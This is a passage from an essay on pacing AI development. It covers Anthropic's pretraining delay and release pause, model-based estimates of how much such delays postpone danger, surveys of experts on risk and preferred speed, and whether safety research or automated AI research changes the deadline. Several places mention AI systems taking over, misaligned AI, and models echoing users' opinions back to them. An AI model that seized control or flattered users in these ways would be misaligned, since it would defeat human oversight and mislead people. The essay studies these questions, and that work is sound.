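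Both companies were reacting to something that had gone wrong. On 30 November Anthropic announced a delay and said that no incident had prompted it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wants the industry to slow down and describes several steps that Anthropic has taken alone.

| Measure | What stops | What continues |
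|---|---|---|
| Training delay | Pretraining of the next model, from November until at least January | Other research and development |
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models, until Anthropic improves the filters that detect misuse | Use inside the company, though Anthropic also limited this for one model |
| Waiting period | Use of each new frontier model in capabilities research, for 14 days after training | The same research with older models |

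Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text and other data. Amodei applies the six weeks to pretraining and gives no fixed length for the release pause. Some news reports confused these first two measures. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), for example, describes the six weeks as a delay to a model's release.

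Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical employees, mainly from teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. A hundred people is about a sixth of McAleese's 2025 count of technical safety staff worldwide, although some of those who moved will work on computer security, which isn't safety research in the survey's sense.

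**It is hard to tell how much Anthropic gives up with the six-week pause.** *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because, he says, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic lost the full six weeks, it would use up 12% to 23% of a 6-to-12-month lead.

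Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The rise doesn't show what investors thought of the delay, because rumours had spread over the weekend that the company had found a way to defeat encryption.

A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, or whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and was ready to use its chips for the later stages of their training anyway. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. Outsiders may also be able to check, since CyberScoop reports that Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture roughly the same access as employees.

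In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that, across its wider record, Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it has to give something up and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances leave it no choice.

### Why a six-week delay may postpone danger by only days

The AI Futures Project put the measures into its computer model of AI progress. In the model, AI systems help with the research that produces better AI systems. The forecasters can compare when a capability arrives with and without a measure. They don't know many of the model's inputs, so they get a wide range of answers and report the median.

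*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a model's median estimate that delaying pretraining by at least 42 days would delay dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, or about 5% to 7% of the pretraining delay. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

The figure is so low largely because Anthropic's researchers keep working. Over the six weeks they can find better training methods and test them on a small scale, so the model they start training in January should be better than the one they would have started in November. The company loses whatever help the earlier model would have given its researchers in the meantime, but it can keep improving the models it has already pretrained. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed an industry-wide limit based on how well pretrained models predict text, and acknowledges that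 it would miss advances made outside pretraining. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) concludes that such a limit would be good, but less good than other ways of slowing progress.

The 14-day wait has a larger effect in the model than the training delay, although it sounds like a smaller concession, because it applies again to every new frontier model and the training delay happens only once. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to the wait throughout the period when AI is speeding up AI research, the full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

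Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is shorter than the combined waits because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. With six more generations of AI models, for example, the waits would total 84 days, but they would delay superintelligence by that much only if research stopped completely during each one.

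Critics who want AI development to stop are unimpressed by either number. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the new measures to slowing to 85.

These estimates depend on a model of something that has never happened, and its authors already favoured a longer slowdown. The reasoning behind the low figure is still convincing, because a company that postpones one step while continuing the others usually loses less time than the postponement lasts.

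But the delay was mainly meant to let Anthropic improve the alignment of its next model and protect the model from theft. If a hundred people spend six weeks on that, they do more than eleven years of one person's work. That work could be very valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrived on exactly the same day, so the figure of two or three days doesn't measure how much safer the delay makes the world. The low figure is mostly evidence against the idea that Anthropic has slowed AI progress, and much weaker evidence against the idea that it gave something up for safety.

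### A survey that put a price on AI leadership

Survey researchers can also ask people directly what they would give up. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, did something close to this in 2026, but it surveyed national security professionals rather than AI researchers. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

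The institute recruited people through professional networks and asked them to suggest others. It sent 350 invitations and offered $150 for completing the survey, and 111 people completed it between 30 April and 15 July. All were based in the United States, and 87% had worked for its government. They included former senior officials and retired generals. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that the sample isn't representative and may include too many people already interested in AI risk. Funding for the survey came from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group behind the 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence.

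Respondents estimated the likelihood of a catastrophe, which the survey defined as AI killing more than 10 million people before 2050. They also gave the highest risk of catastrophe they thought society should accept, in the report's words, "in exchange for the economic and strategic benefits of AI leadership".

| Highest acceptable risk of catastrophe | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Below 1% | 35% |
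| 1% to below 5% | 15% (the remainder) |
| 5% or higher | 26% |
| Too uncertain to say | 24% |

The Institute for Security and Technology then compared the highest risk each person would accept with that person's own estimate of the risk. Its press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), reports that 61% put the risk at or above their limit. The release doesn't mention that only 56 people gave definite answers to both questions, so the 61% is 34 people, or 31% of everyone who took the survey.

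Even among the 56, there is a majority only if ties are included. For 25 of them (45%), the estimated risk fell in a higher range than the limit they would accept, and for another nine (16%), both fell in the same range. Someone who chose "1% to 5%" both times might think the risk is 2% and be willing to accept 4%. So fewer than half clearly believed the risk was too high to be justified by the benefits of AI leadership.

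When the institute asked about speed and safety, the most popular answer was "balanced", with 38%. Another 32% leaned towards safety or strongly prioritized it, and 29% did the same for speed. This looks a lot like the three-way split among AI researchers on pace. About 36 people favored safety, close to the 34 whose estimate of the risk reached their limit. They may be largely the same people, in which case asking people what they would give up revealed a division that already existed.

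**None of these questions required respondents to give anything up for safety research.** Respondents who found the risk too high could have wanted to reduce it by slowing down, doing more research or passing stricter laws. The survey came closest when it had respondents divide 100 points of funding among six fields, but these combined AI with other technologies, such as robotics and quantum computing, and did not include safety research. About three quarters rated testing and evaluation as effective against catastrophic risk, but that rating did not require them to give anything up.

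In their written answers, some respondents wanted to move resources into arms control even if AI systems became less capable as a result. Others put winning the competition first.

### Why low spending need not mean insincerity

A company can want more safety research and still be afraid to do it alone. Suppose that moving a tenth of its computing power to safety slows its capabilities research by a tenth, a delay of about five weeks over a year. Its rivals would gain those five weeks on it if they did nothing, but not if a law made every company do the same.

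The same reasoning applies to stopping altogether. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post imagines a company that thinks superintelligence has an 80% chance of going well if the company builds it quickly, and a 60% chance if a rival does. Such a company would make things worse by stopping alone. It should still support a slowdown that binds everyone if it thinks that would raise the chance above 80%. However, every company can believe that it is the careful one, even though they can't all be right.

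If competition is the obstacle, companies should offer to do more when their rivals must do it too. Anthropic has done this. It is trying a 14-day wait by itself, but Amodei wants a law that makes every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. He also wants the government to be able to block dangerous training runs. This is consistent with competition holding Anthropic back, but also with Anthropic expecting that Congress will never pass the law.

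Competition is less able to explain why a company doesn't fund safety research that would hardly slow it down. A large technology company could pay for university research on verification without taking any chips away from its next model. Governments have even less of an excuse, since the British institute, for example, isn't racing to release anything.

A shortage of good projects could explain some of this. Specialists surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues thought an extra $10 million over two years would bring little progress on some important problems. New researchers also need experienced ones to supervise them, so a field of 600 people could not use ten times its budget well next year. If this shortage were the main obstacle, funders would have money left over, and most of the proposals they rejected would be weak.

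A shortage of researchers can't explain what happened to OpenAI's superalignment team, which had experienced leaders and was asking for chips. The supply of researchers also doesn't look entirely fixed, since Anthropic moved more than 100 people from its own models to safety and security work. People who switch may need months to become useful in a new subject, but any company willing to build its next model with fewer people could have done the same.

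## Whether safety research speeds up AI, and whether it can replace time

Someone can want more safety research without taking a side on the pace of AI progress only if two conditions hold, and both are open to doubt. The research must not itself speed AI up much, and researchers must be able to finish it in the time that pace leaves them.

### A safety method that made AI easier to sell

The best-known case of safety work speeding up AI is training on human feedback. In 2017 a group at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to give AI systems goals that nobody could write as a formula. The group included Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, who later helped lead OpenAI's superalignment team. The researchers showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which clip came closer to a backflip. They trained a second model to predict these choices, then used its predictions to reward the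 robot for movements people were likely to prefer. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach the robot a backflip.

The method worked even better on language models. OpenAI's GPT-3 continued whatever text a user typed, so it might follow a question with more questions. OpenAI trained versions of it on people's ratings of its answers. In early 2022 the company reported that people preferred answers from a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained in much the same way, came out that November and had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January. Its success attracted a great deal of money and many competitors.

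It is harder to say how much of this the safety researchers caused. Christiano argued in January 2023 that they had made only a small difference, because simpler methods, such as training on answers that people had written, worked nearly as well. He also thought companies would increasingly have adopted human feedback without safety researchers. If companies would otherwise have adopted it a year later, the safety work brought the boom forward by at most a year, which is still long compared with Anthropic's six-week training delay.

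Safety research can also affect pace without making any model more capable. For example, anyone who builds or funds a better filter for detecting misuse will shorten Anthropic's pause on releasing new frontier models. Anthropic intends this, and the release may well be safer as a result.

### How closely safety scores follow capability

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues examined whether common safety benchmarks measure anything different from general capability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They then gave each model one capability score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted mix of tests that best separates the models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test results.

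They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% means there is no consistent relationship, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. On every benchmark, a higher score means a safer model.

| What the benchmark rewards | Correlation with capability |
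|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising stronger AI systems | 88.8% |
| Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Giving the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Resisting prompts people have written to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
| Not repeating the user's own opinion back | −66.8% |
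| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The general-ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first four safety benchmarks in the table follow capability more closely than these tests follow each other. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied closely follow capability.

A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Ren and colleagues scored the calibration of language models in two common ways. One score had a correlation of only 20.1% with the models' accuracy, while the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% because it also rewards a model for being right. A company could improve its Brier score by training a larger model and then announce that its models had become better at expressing uncertainty.

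This is good evidence about benchmarks but much weaker evidence about research. The fact that capable models score well on a safety test does not show that work on safety makes models capable. The result does suggest that a funder who pays for higher scores on the first four benchmarks could easily end up paying for capabilities research. Ren and colleagues also did not test anything from fields without established benchmarks, such as interpretability, and the models they tested all date from 2024 or earlier.

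In 2025 Ren and others published a test called MASK, which tries to separate honesty from accuracy. It compares the answer a model gives under neutral conditions with what the model says when pressured to state something else. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Safety researchers can therefore choose targets that a company won't reach just by building a bigger model.

### When faster progress cancels the benefit

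In the earlier example with invented figures, the slow pace carried a 12% risk of catastrophe, and added research cut this by a tenth, to 10.8%. If the research also sped up AI enough to raise the risk to 13.5%, cutting that by a tenth would leave 12.15%, slightly more than the 12% risk without added research.

The break-even point is 12% ÷ 0.9, or about 13.3%. So the research does net harm if faster progress adds more than about 1.3 percentage points of risk, which is a sixth of the difference in risk between the slow and fast paces. If the research removed a fifth of the risk instead of a tenth, the break-even point would be 15%, and the same increase to 13.5% would still leave the world better off, with a risk of 10.8%.

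Research that improves safety only a little is therefore worth doing only if it barely speeds up AI progress. This favours work such as testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, since the test does not make the model better at anything. It counts against projects that mainly produce a more useful product, even if the people working on them care only about safety.

### How much time more researchers can save

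Research also takes time, and money can buy only some of it. Some tasks are parallel, meaning that different people can do them at once, such as testing a thousand models for hidden flaws. Others are serial, because each step has to wait for the one before. A team that wants to know whether a new training method produces an honest model has to train the model, study it, correct the method and train again. A simple formula for the time needed is

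time needed = serial work + (parallel work ÷ number of researchers)

Suppose that making advanced AI safe takes one year of serial work and 1,000 researcher-years of parallel work.

| Researchers | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 500 | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 2 years |
| 2,000 | 1 year 6 months |
| 10,000 | about 1 year 1 month |
| 1,000,000 | just over 1 year |

The first 500 extra researchers save a year, and the next 1,000 save only six months. The work takes at least a year, however many researchers are added. Computer engineers know this limit as Amdahl's law, which describes how much faster a program can run on additional processors. The work would probably take longer in practice, because large groups spend time coordinating and new people need training.

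If dangerous AI will arrive in 30 months, a field of 500 people would finish six months late, but 667 people would finish on time, so a funder could solve the problem by paying for another 167. If it will arrive in 15 months, the field needs 4,000 people, which may be more than anyone could find. If it will arrive in nine months, no budget is large enough, and the research will be finished in time only if AI progress slows or somebody shortens the serial work.

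Someone who expects the 30-month deadline can consistently ask for more research without having an opinion on pace, but someone who expects the nine-month deadline can do so only if they think unfinished research would do enough good by itself. It might do some good, since a method for monitoring AI agents could be ready by then even if a method for aligning them was not. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how much serial work alignment involves. Some proposals do require serial time, however. For example, the MIRI treaty might require alignment researchers to show a record of success over several years, which would take several years no matter how many people worked on it.

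Safety research makes this problem worse when it speeds up capabilities. If the added research brought the 30-month deadline forward by three months, the field would need 800 people instead of 667. Nate Soares of MIRI argued in 2022 that work that advances both alignment and capabilities can use up serial time that alignment needs, even if it looks like an even trade.

### Whether AI can shorten the work

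AI systems might do much of the safety research themselves. OpenAI's superalignment team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one and run it on a very large scale. Anthropic has since had AI agents propose and test ideas on the open problem of how people can supervise a strong system with the help of a weaker one.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives an idea of how far automation has come, although its figures are for AI research in general. It estimates how often OpenAI's agents finish tasks without human help, and groups the tasks by how long they would take a person. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the results.

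| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

These gains mostly help with the parallel work. By mid-August OpenAI's agents were doing about 3.1 workdays for every workday of its human researchers. On the generous assumption that an agent's workday is worth as much as a person's, 500 researchers with the same help would do the work of 2,050 and would need about 18 months instead of 36. They would meet the 30-month deadline but still miss the nine-month one.

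To meet the nine-month deadline, AI would have to speed up the serial work as well. If it cut the serial work from a year to six months, three months would remain, enough for 4,000 researchers or their AI equivalents to finish the parallel work.

Some serial work consists of thinking, and an AI system that thinks faster than a person could shorten it a great deal. But current agents seem weakest at deciding what to do next, and a human researcher who notices a dead end in the first week saves months of serial time. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, which covers an earlier set of OpenAI figures, reports that high-level planning was only a small part of what agents did, and that people had to step in at least once on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded. Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an experiment that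 gave agents the research questions from unpublished papers and had the human researchers grade their work. The agents could handle the engineering, but they did poorly at choosing hypotheses and did not start over when an approach had clearly failed.

Other serial work involves waiting, such as for a training run that lasts months. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider this a possible bottleneck, but expect that developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs. Shorter runs would help safety researchers who train models to test a method, but not anyone who wants to see whether a system still behaves well after a year of use.

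### Why the deadline moves too

The same agents that help safety researchers also help companies build more capable AI. In September 2026, a group of 22 researchers published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) through a programme at the University of Cambridge. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. The paper warns that automated research could compress years of AI progress into months or less. Only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research and development, but automation could add the equivalent of millions more, because a company can run many copies of an AI system in parallel.

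Whether this produces runaway progress depends on what economists call the returns to research effort, which Eth and Davidson measure as the number of times AI software doubles in quality when total research effort doubles. At a return of exactly 1, better software makes up for the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. Progress keeps accelerating if the return is above 1. Below 1, it slows down unless people add more computing power or staff.

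Sina's *AI一年进展或压缩到五周* (2026), a Chinese report on the Cambridge paper, gives central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the returns to research, based on the history of three areas of AI research. If AI fully automated the research, returns stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half. A year's progress at today's speed would take about five weeks.

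Those are large assumptions, because computing power and electricity cannot grow as quickly as the number of AI researchers, and millions of agents might pursue the same few ideas. Chan and colleagues found no evidence that the explosion had begun. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that experts disagree on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or level off, and warns that new data may not settle the matter.

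A smaller acceleration seems to be under way. Evaluators at METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in the past year as they would previously have risen in two, and that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, though with substantial uncertainty. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly double the earlier pace.

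A doubling of this kind would cut the 30-month deadline to 15 months. If AI also doubled the speed of the parallel safety work but not the serial year, 500 researchers would need 24 months instead of 36. They would finish nine months late instead of six, even though each of them was more productive. If AI doubled the speed of the serial work too, they would need 18 months and finish three months late. So automated safety research can make up for a faster pace only if it speeds up the serial work, and a team that was already behind would need it to speed up that work more than AI speeds up capabilities research.

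There are reasons to expect the opposite. Agents have improved fastest at tasks with answers that a computer can check. Capabilities researchers have many such tasks, but it is often unclear whether a safety method has worked. The estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 come from AI research in general, and the figure for safety research might be lower. Even when research keeps up, putting it to use may take longer. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI that speeds up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, but people still have to manufacture, transport and inject a vaccine.

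The people closest to automated research do not treat it as a substitute for time. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop ways to constrain an intelligence explosion, such as a limit on how fast capabilities grow. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki called for companies to slow down voluntarily in the same week that OpenAI published details of how AI was speeding up its research.

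### Whether safety researchers need frontier models

Opponents of a slowdown can reply that safety research depends on progress in AI. Researchers cannot study a dangerous behaviour before some model shows it, so slowing AI down might also slow safety research. In a 2023 statement of its views on safety, Anthropic used this argument to explain why it builds frontier models. Anthropic sells these models and so benefits from the argument, which may still be correct.

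Results from Ren and colleagues offer it some support. More capable models were more likely to repeat a user's opinion back and knew more that could help someone make a weapon, so researchers with only small models would have underestimated both problems. They might also have spent years trying to stop models from repeating common misconceptions, which larger models largely stopped doing without any special effort. But more capable models were no better at resisting attempts to get around their safeguards, which suggests researchers can study that weakness quite well in smaller ones.

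Where the argument is right, it affects *when* to slow down more than whether to. Suppose a model good enough to study arrives in month 6 and a dangerous one in month 15. If research that needs the first model takes a year because each step depends on the one before, it will finish in month 18, three months after the dangerous model arrives.

| Policy | Model to study | Dangerous model | Time between them |
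|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Month 6 | Month 15 | 9 months |
| Stop for a year now | Month 18 | Month 27 | 9 months |
| Half speed throughout | Month 12 | Month 30 | 18 months |
| Normal speed to month 6, then a nine-month pause | Month 6 | Month 24 | 18 months |

Stopping for a year at the start does not help this kind of research, although society could use the year to prepare in other ways. Researchers get the time they need if progress runs at half speed or if it pauses after the first model arrives, but the pause brings the benefits of AI six months sooner. Pausing at that point is close to Bostrom's proposal to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly.

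Month 6 is hard to recognize when it comes. If MIRI is right, the first system to show the worst problems might also be the first that people cannot control, and a developer who waits for a model worth studying could build that system. Researchers also still have much to study in existing models, and until they exhaust those, they could use a pause to catch up.

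## Whether timelines explain what experts want on pace

A common explanation for the disagreement about pace is that researchers expect advanced AI at different times. Someone who expects human-level AI in five years may want to slow down because safety research will not be ready by then, while someone who expects it in 2070 sees no need to slow down.

Experts' timelines differ enough that they could explain the disagreement about pace. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a poll from April and May 2026 on when AI will outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting events) in 2047. The organisers of a meeting of AI safety leaders surveyed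 participants in February 2026, and the median answer was 2033 for AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. The two milestones differ, but that does not obviously explain the 17-year gap between the experts and the safety leaders.

Medians also don't show how much forecasts vary. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), an earlier paper on the institute's panel, about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

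### Date, danger and preferred speed

Discussions of timelines often mix up three things: when someone expects AI to reach a stated level, how likely they think it is to cause a disaster, and how fast they want it to progress. The speed they want depends on the other two and on what they value.

For example, two hypothetical researchers, Ann and Ben, both expect human-level AI in 2032. Both think it would prevent 30 million deaths a year, so a five-year delay would result in 150 million more deaths. They disagree only about the chance that AI kills all eight billion people.

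| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Expected date | 2032 | 2032 |
| Risk without a delay | 20% | 2% |
| Risk with a five-year delay | 10% | 1% |
| Expected lives saved by the lower risk | 800 million | 80 million |
| Lives lost by waiting | 150 million | 150 million |

Ann wants the delay, but Ben does not. He would even prefer AI to arrive sooner, as long as each year gained adds less than about 0.4 percentage points of risk (30 million lives out of eight billion).

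If Ann and Ben both moved their forecasts to 2050 and kept their other numbers the same, neither would change their mind, because the date is not part of the calculation. It matters only if it changes one of the other numbers. Ann might think researchers will have solved most of the problem by 2050, so that the risk would be 2% without a delay and 1% with one. She would then agree with Ben. An early date is therefore a reason to slow down only for people who think the danger is large and that more time would reduce it.

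Two people can also agree on the date and the danger but disagree on pace. Someone who accepts all of Ben's figures but gives weight to future generations, which Bostrom's calculation does not, could easily want the delay.

Many experts think the speed of progress itself affects the danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of a deadly AI-related global catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt. But the scenarios also differ in how capable AI becomes. In the slow one it is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. Experts who accept both percentages could still disagree about whether such powerful AI is worth eight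 more percentage points of risk.

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of training on human feedback, fits the timeline explanation well. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. But his timeline is only part of his reason. In Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he warns against building superintelligence "without more robust alignment", which would be a reason to wait regardless of when superintelligence became possible.

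Matthew Barnett is at the other end. In August 2025 he took part in *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, an informal set of online polls, and noted that he favoured acceleration more than anyone else who had voted by then. But he supports leaving AI development alone only as a temporary policy, based on his view of the impact and risks of existing systems. If the systems became more dangerous, he might want a different policy even if they arrived exactly when he expected.

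### Surveys that asked about speed

Tech Brew (2025) reports that in a 2024 University College London survey of researchers, about four in ten respondents opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% were in favour.

People can oppose maximum speed and still be happy with the current speed, so the four in ten who opposed it do not necessarily all want a slowdown. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the 35% who preferred slower progress chose it over the current speed. The London result is therefore not evidence that support for slowing down grew between the two surveys.

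The London team also asked whether AI research will inevitably lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Of the respondents, 51% said yes and 24% said no, and those who said yes were more likely to support developing AI as quickly as possible. This fits poorly with the timeline explanation, under which people who expect AGI sooner should be the ones who want to slow down. People who think AGI is inevitable presumably expect it sooner, on average, than people who doubt that it will ever come.

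However, the question gave no date, and someone could believe AGI is inevitable but still 150 years away. Enthusiasm about AI could also explain the link, since enthusiastic researchers may both expect more from AI and want it sooner. Others may reason that if AGI is coming anyway, there is little point in waiting.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked more directly when people should build AGI, which the survey defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 responded, or about 10%. They could choose one of four answers:

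- never;
- eventually, but not soon;
- soon, but not as fast as possible;
- as fast as possible.

Most of the AI safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon". People in industry were more divided. Field writes that "36" of them preferred rapid development, which must be a percentage, because the survey had far fewer than 36 people from industry. The shares Field gives for each profession match whole numbers of people out of 86, not 111: 57 academics, 14 people in industry, 8 safety researchers and 7 others. So the 36% was probably five of the 14 people in industry. Field found little consensus within or between the professions, but groups this small can't show much about how the professions differ.

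The survey is more useful for the beliefs that go with each preference. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
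| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Safety researchers differed from academics on timelines, but they differed slightly more on whether people could turn off a badly behaved AI and on whether the risks were overstated. Comparing professions therefore can't separate how much timelines affect the pace experts want from how much their views of the danger do.

Comparing people by the speed they preferred is a little more informative. Those who wanted AGI soon rated the statement about turning AIs off 3.4 on average, and those who never wanted it rated it 1.8. Field's network of the strongest correlations in the data contains preferred timing and five beliefs, all about whether AI is dangerous or will have goals of its own. It does not include the statement that AGI is too far away to worry about, although Field says this statement was closely related to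 other beliefs in the survey. In this sample, beliefs about danger and control therefore seem to explain preferred speed at least as well as beliefs about when AGI will arrive.

All three professions tended to reject the idea that safety work wastes time, and 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 42% thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. At least 19% must therefore have agreed with both statements (77% + 42% − 100%), so respondents did not need to expect AGI soon to think that researchers should take the risks seriously. Some who agreed with both may have had nearer catastrophes in mind, such as AI-assisted biological attacks.

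AI Impacts could test the timeline explanation on a much larger sample, because its 2023 survey covered both forecasts and preferred pace. It could check whether the respondents who expected human-level AI earliest also preferred slower progress. Researchers could also run a new survey and randomly tell respondents to assume that AGI will arrive in 2030 or in 2050 before they choose a speed. If the date mattered most, the two groups would give quite different answers.

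### Researchers who agreed on the danger

The timeline explanation also implies that people who agree about the danger and the timeline should mostly agree about what to do. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, come close to testing half of this. They interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, nine were in academia, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

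Twenty of the 25 experts named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Seventeen described a similar path towards it, in which AI gets very good at writing code, then takes over parts of research projects, and finally does whole projects alone. They disagreed about when this would happen and how fast AI would improve afterwards. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the frontier companies.

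The researchers were also split on "red lines", meaning limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if an AI system crosses them. Some thought certain remedies could be worse than the problem. Almost all the researchers favoured measures to make companies more transparent.

Support for transparency looks a lot like the agreement on safety research. Transparency is useful whether progress is fast or slow, and supporting it doesn't commit anyone to stopping, whereas a red line might. Disagreement about dates could explain part of the split on red lines, since a limit on automated research seems more urgent to someone who expects such research next year. But that person could also oppose a red line because they doubt anyone could enforce it.

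The interviewees were not typical AI researchers. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of whom had published on AI systems that improve themselves, and found ten of the 25 interviewees through personal contacts and recommendations. People who have thought hard about a danger are more likely to call it urgent, so the twenty out of 25 who did are weak evidence of what the field as a whole thinks. The split on red lines is harder to explain by how the interviewees were chosen, and it shows that even specialists who share a concern can disagree about the remedy.

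### AI safety leaders

The safety leaders with the median date of 2033 were attending the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for people who work on threats to humanity's survival. Fifty-nine of them allowed the organisers to publish their answers.

The experts agreed much more about when AGI would arrive than about the danger. The middle half of their dates for AGI fell between 2031 and 2036. The middle half of their estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 ranged from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. People with earlier dates tended to expect more danger, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in dates accounted for about 6% of the variation in estimates of the danger. With 59 people, a correlation this weak could be due to chance.

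This is weaker evidence against the timeline explanation than it seems, because someone who expects AGI in 2090 is unlikely to become a leader in AI safety or be invited to the meeting. When nearly everyone in a sample expects AGI within about ten years, differences in timelines can't explain much of the disagreement within it, even if they explain a lot of the disagreement among AI researchers in general.

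The selection affects the other results too. One critic estimated that the invitees represent perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety, and objected to presenting their views as those of the field's leaders. The organisers agreed that the invitations favoured people with similar views, but thought the critic overstated how much the meeting's reading list had influenced the answers.

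Expected dates for AGI did seem to affect what these people wanted to fund. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards putting more resources into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned towards putting in less. When respondents could choose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth out of 14. Advocacy and policy ranked highest. Respondents may think technical research is vital but already better funded than the alternatives. Still, its low ranking is striking given that their median estimate of the risk of extinction or disempowerment was 25%.

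The organisers did not ask respondents how fast AI should advance. But one wrote that slowing or pausing AI should be its own category and deserved "much more", because plans that rely on going at full speed look so fragile.

### Whether researchers have become keener to slow down since 2023

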